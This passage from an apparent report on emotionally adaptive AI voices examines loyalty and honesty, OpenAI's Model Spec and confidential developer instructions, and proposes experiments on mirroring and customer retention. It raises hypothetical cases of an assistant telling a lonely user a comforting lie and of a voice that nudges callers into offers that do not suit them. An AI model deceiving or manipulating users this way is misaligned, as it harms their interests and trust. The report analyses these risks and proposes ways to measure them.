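A company can reduce this problem by asking him about his aims at a calm moment, in a neutral voice, and by letting him change his answer. It can't eliminate the problem, though, because he may sincerely choose the evening talks and still be worse off. Loyalty explains the verdicts better than honesty or welfare does alone, but it needs honesty as a limit. If he wants above all to feel missed, an assistant designed only to be loyal might tell him the comforting lie that it missed him.

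### OpenAI's own standard

AI developers have begun to publish their own standards, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents these values as a basis for good judgement in situations that instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care includes considering the circumstances of the people affected.

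These values overlap with most of the frameworks above. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described an earlier default style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful", but the 2026 revision drops most of the detailed style guidance and lets style adapt to what people prefer. That leaves plenty of room for mirroring, since many people would probably say they prefer it. The limits on agreement are firmer. Newsroom America reports that users can ask the model to argue from a particular perspective, but that it should not adopt one merely because they seem to want to hear it.

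Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets that the revision cut passages on kindness and on loving humanity, which he considers substantive. He sees the document as a set of rules for action, and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models as putting more emphasis on character. In this report's terms, OpenAI has moved further from virtue ethics.

Mowshowitz also quotes the passage most relevant to influence. According to it, a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people, and one that privately decides what someone really wants undermines their agency. The model should instead raise considerations the user may have overlooked, such as the chance of regretting an angry email, and leave the decision to the user. This approach is close to loyalty to a person's own aims and is a sensible response to the widower's conflict. An assistant could ask him once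 whether he has spoken to his sister lately, then talk to him whatever he answers.

The Spec protects users less when they and a business want different things. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within the developers' limits. In the cancellation call, the streaming company is the developer. In an example from the October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a company tells its customer service assistant that it cannot give refunds and that it should use "empathetic language" when refusing them. The company allows the assistant to reveal the first instruction but not the second. According to OpenAI, the model should tell the customer about the refund rule without disclosing the instruction to use empathetic language.

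A polite refusal does little harm, and companies have long trained clerks to give one. But a streaming company could write the same kind of instruction for the sales version and keep it just as private. The 2025 edition forbids a model from quietly applying instructions in a way that would mislead the user, except when the developer has explicitly marked those instructions as confidential. Mowshowitz describes the order of authority as fundamentally unchanged in 2026. Faithfulness to human intent is therefore a weaker standard than loyalty to the caller, because some of that intent is the company's.

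The 2025 edition told the model to help distressed users feel heard without "pretending to know what the user is going through". That is a good rule for words but harder to apply to a voice, because a catch in the assistant's breath can suggest shared pain even when its words don't. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, so tests are better evidence of how the models behave than the document is.

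### What a design team could measure

A team could first test whether mirroring still improves retention when callers are honestly told why the company chose the voice. It would randomly assign tired callers to four groups, with a mirroring or an even voice, and with or without a notice explaining the choice. If mirroring raises retention by three percentage points without the notice and not at all with it, the gain depended on callers not knowing the reason. Detecting that difference would take about 8,600 callers in each group, twice as many per group as a simple comparison of two voices, but manageable for a large company. The team should also ask callers afterwards what the notice said, since a gain might persist only because they weren't listening to it.

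The company can test whether the softened voice helps callers judge the offer or just makes them accept it. It knows which callers watch something most evenings and which have watched nothing for two months. Half-price television is a reasonable deal for the first group and a poor one for the second, so a voice that helps callers judge the offer should widen the gap between their acceptance rates. If the voice raises acceptance equally in both groups, it is leading people to accept the offer whether or not it suits them.

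Regret is harder to measure, because nobody can tell which callers stayed because of the voice. The team can instead compare all the callers who heard each voice. Suppose 58% stay after hearing a softened voice and 55% after an even one, but three months later, 48% of all callers in each group have stayed and are glad they did. The softened voice has then kept three more subscribers per hundred callers without increasing the number who are glad they stayed.

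A team building the clarity version should check whether it needs mirroring. It could compare a voice that slows down for tired callers with one that speaks slowly and plainly to everybody, and ask callers in both groups what they will pay next month and when. If both groups answer equally accurately, the plain voice is the better choice, since it doesn't have to measure anyone's mood.

Testing an assistant that people use every day would take the team months and require the users' agreement. The team could ask new users, in writing, what they want from the assistant and how often they see friends and family, then give half of them an adaptive voice and half an even one. Every month it would repeat both questions and ask whether the assistant was helping with what they had wanted at the start. The team should decide in advance how large a fall in time spent with other people would make it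 withdraw the adaptive voice, because the decision will be harder once it has seen the subscription figures.
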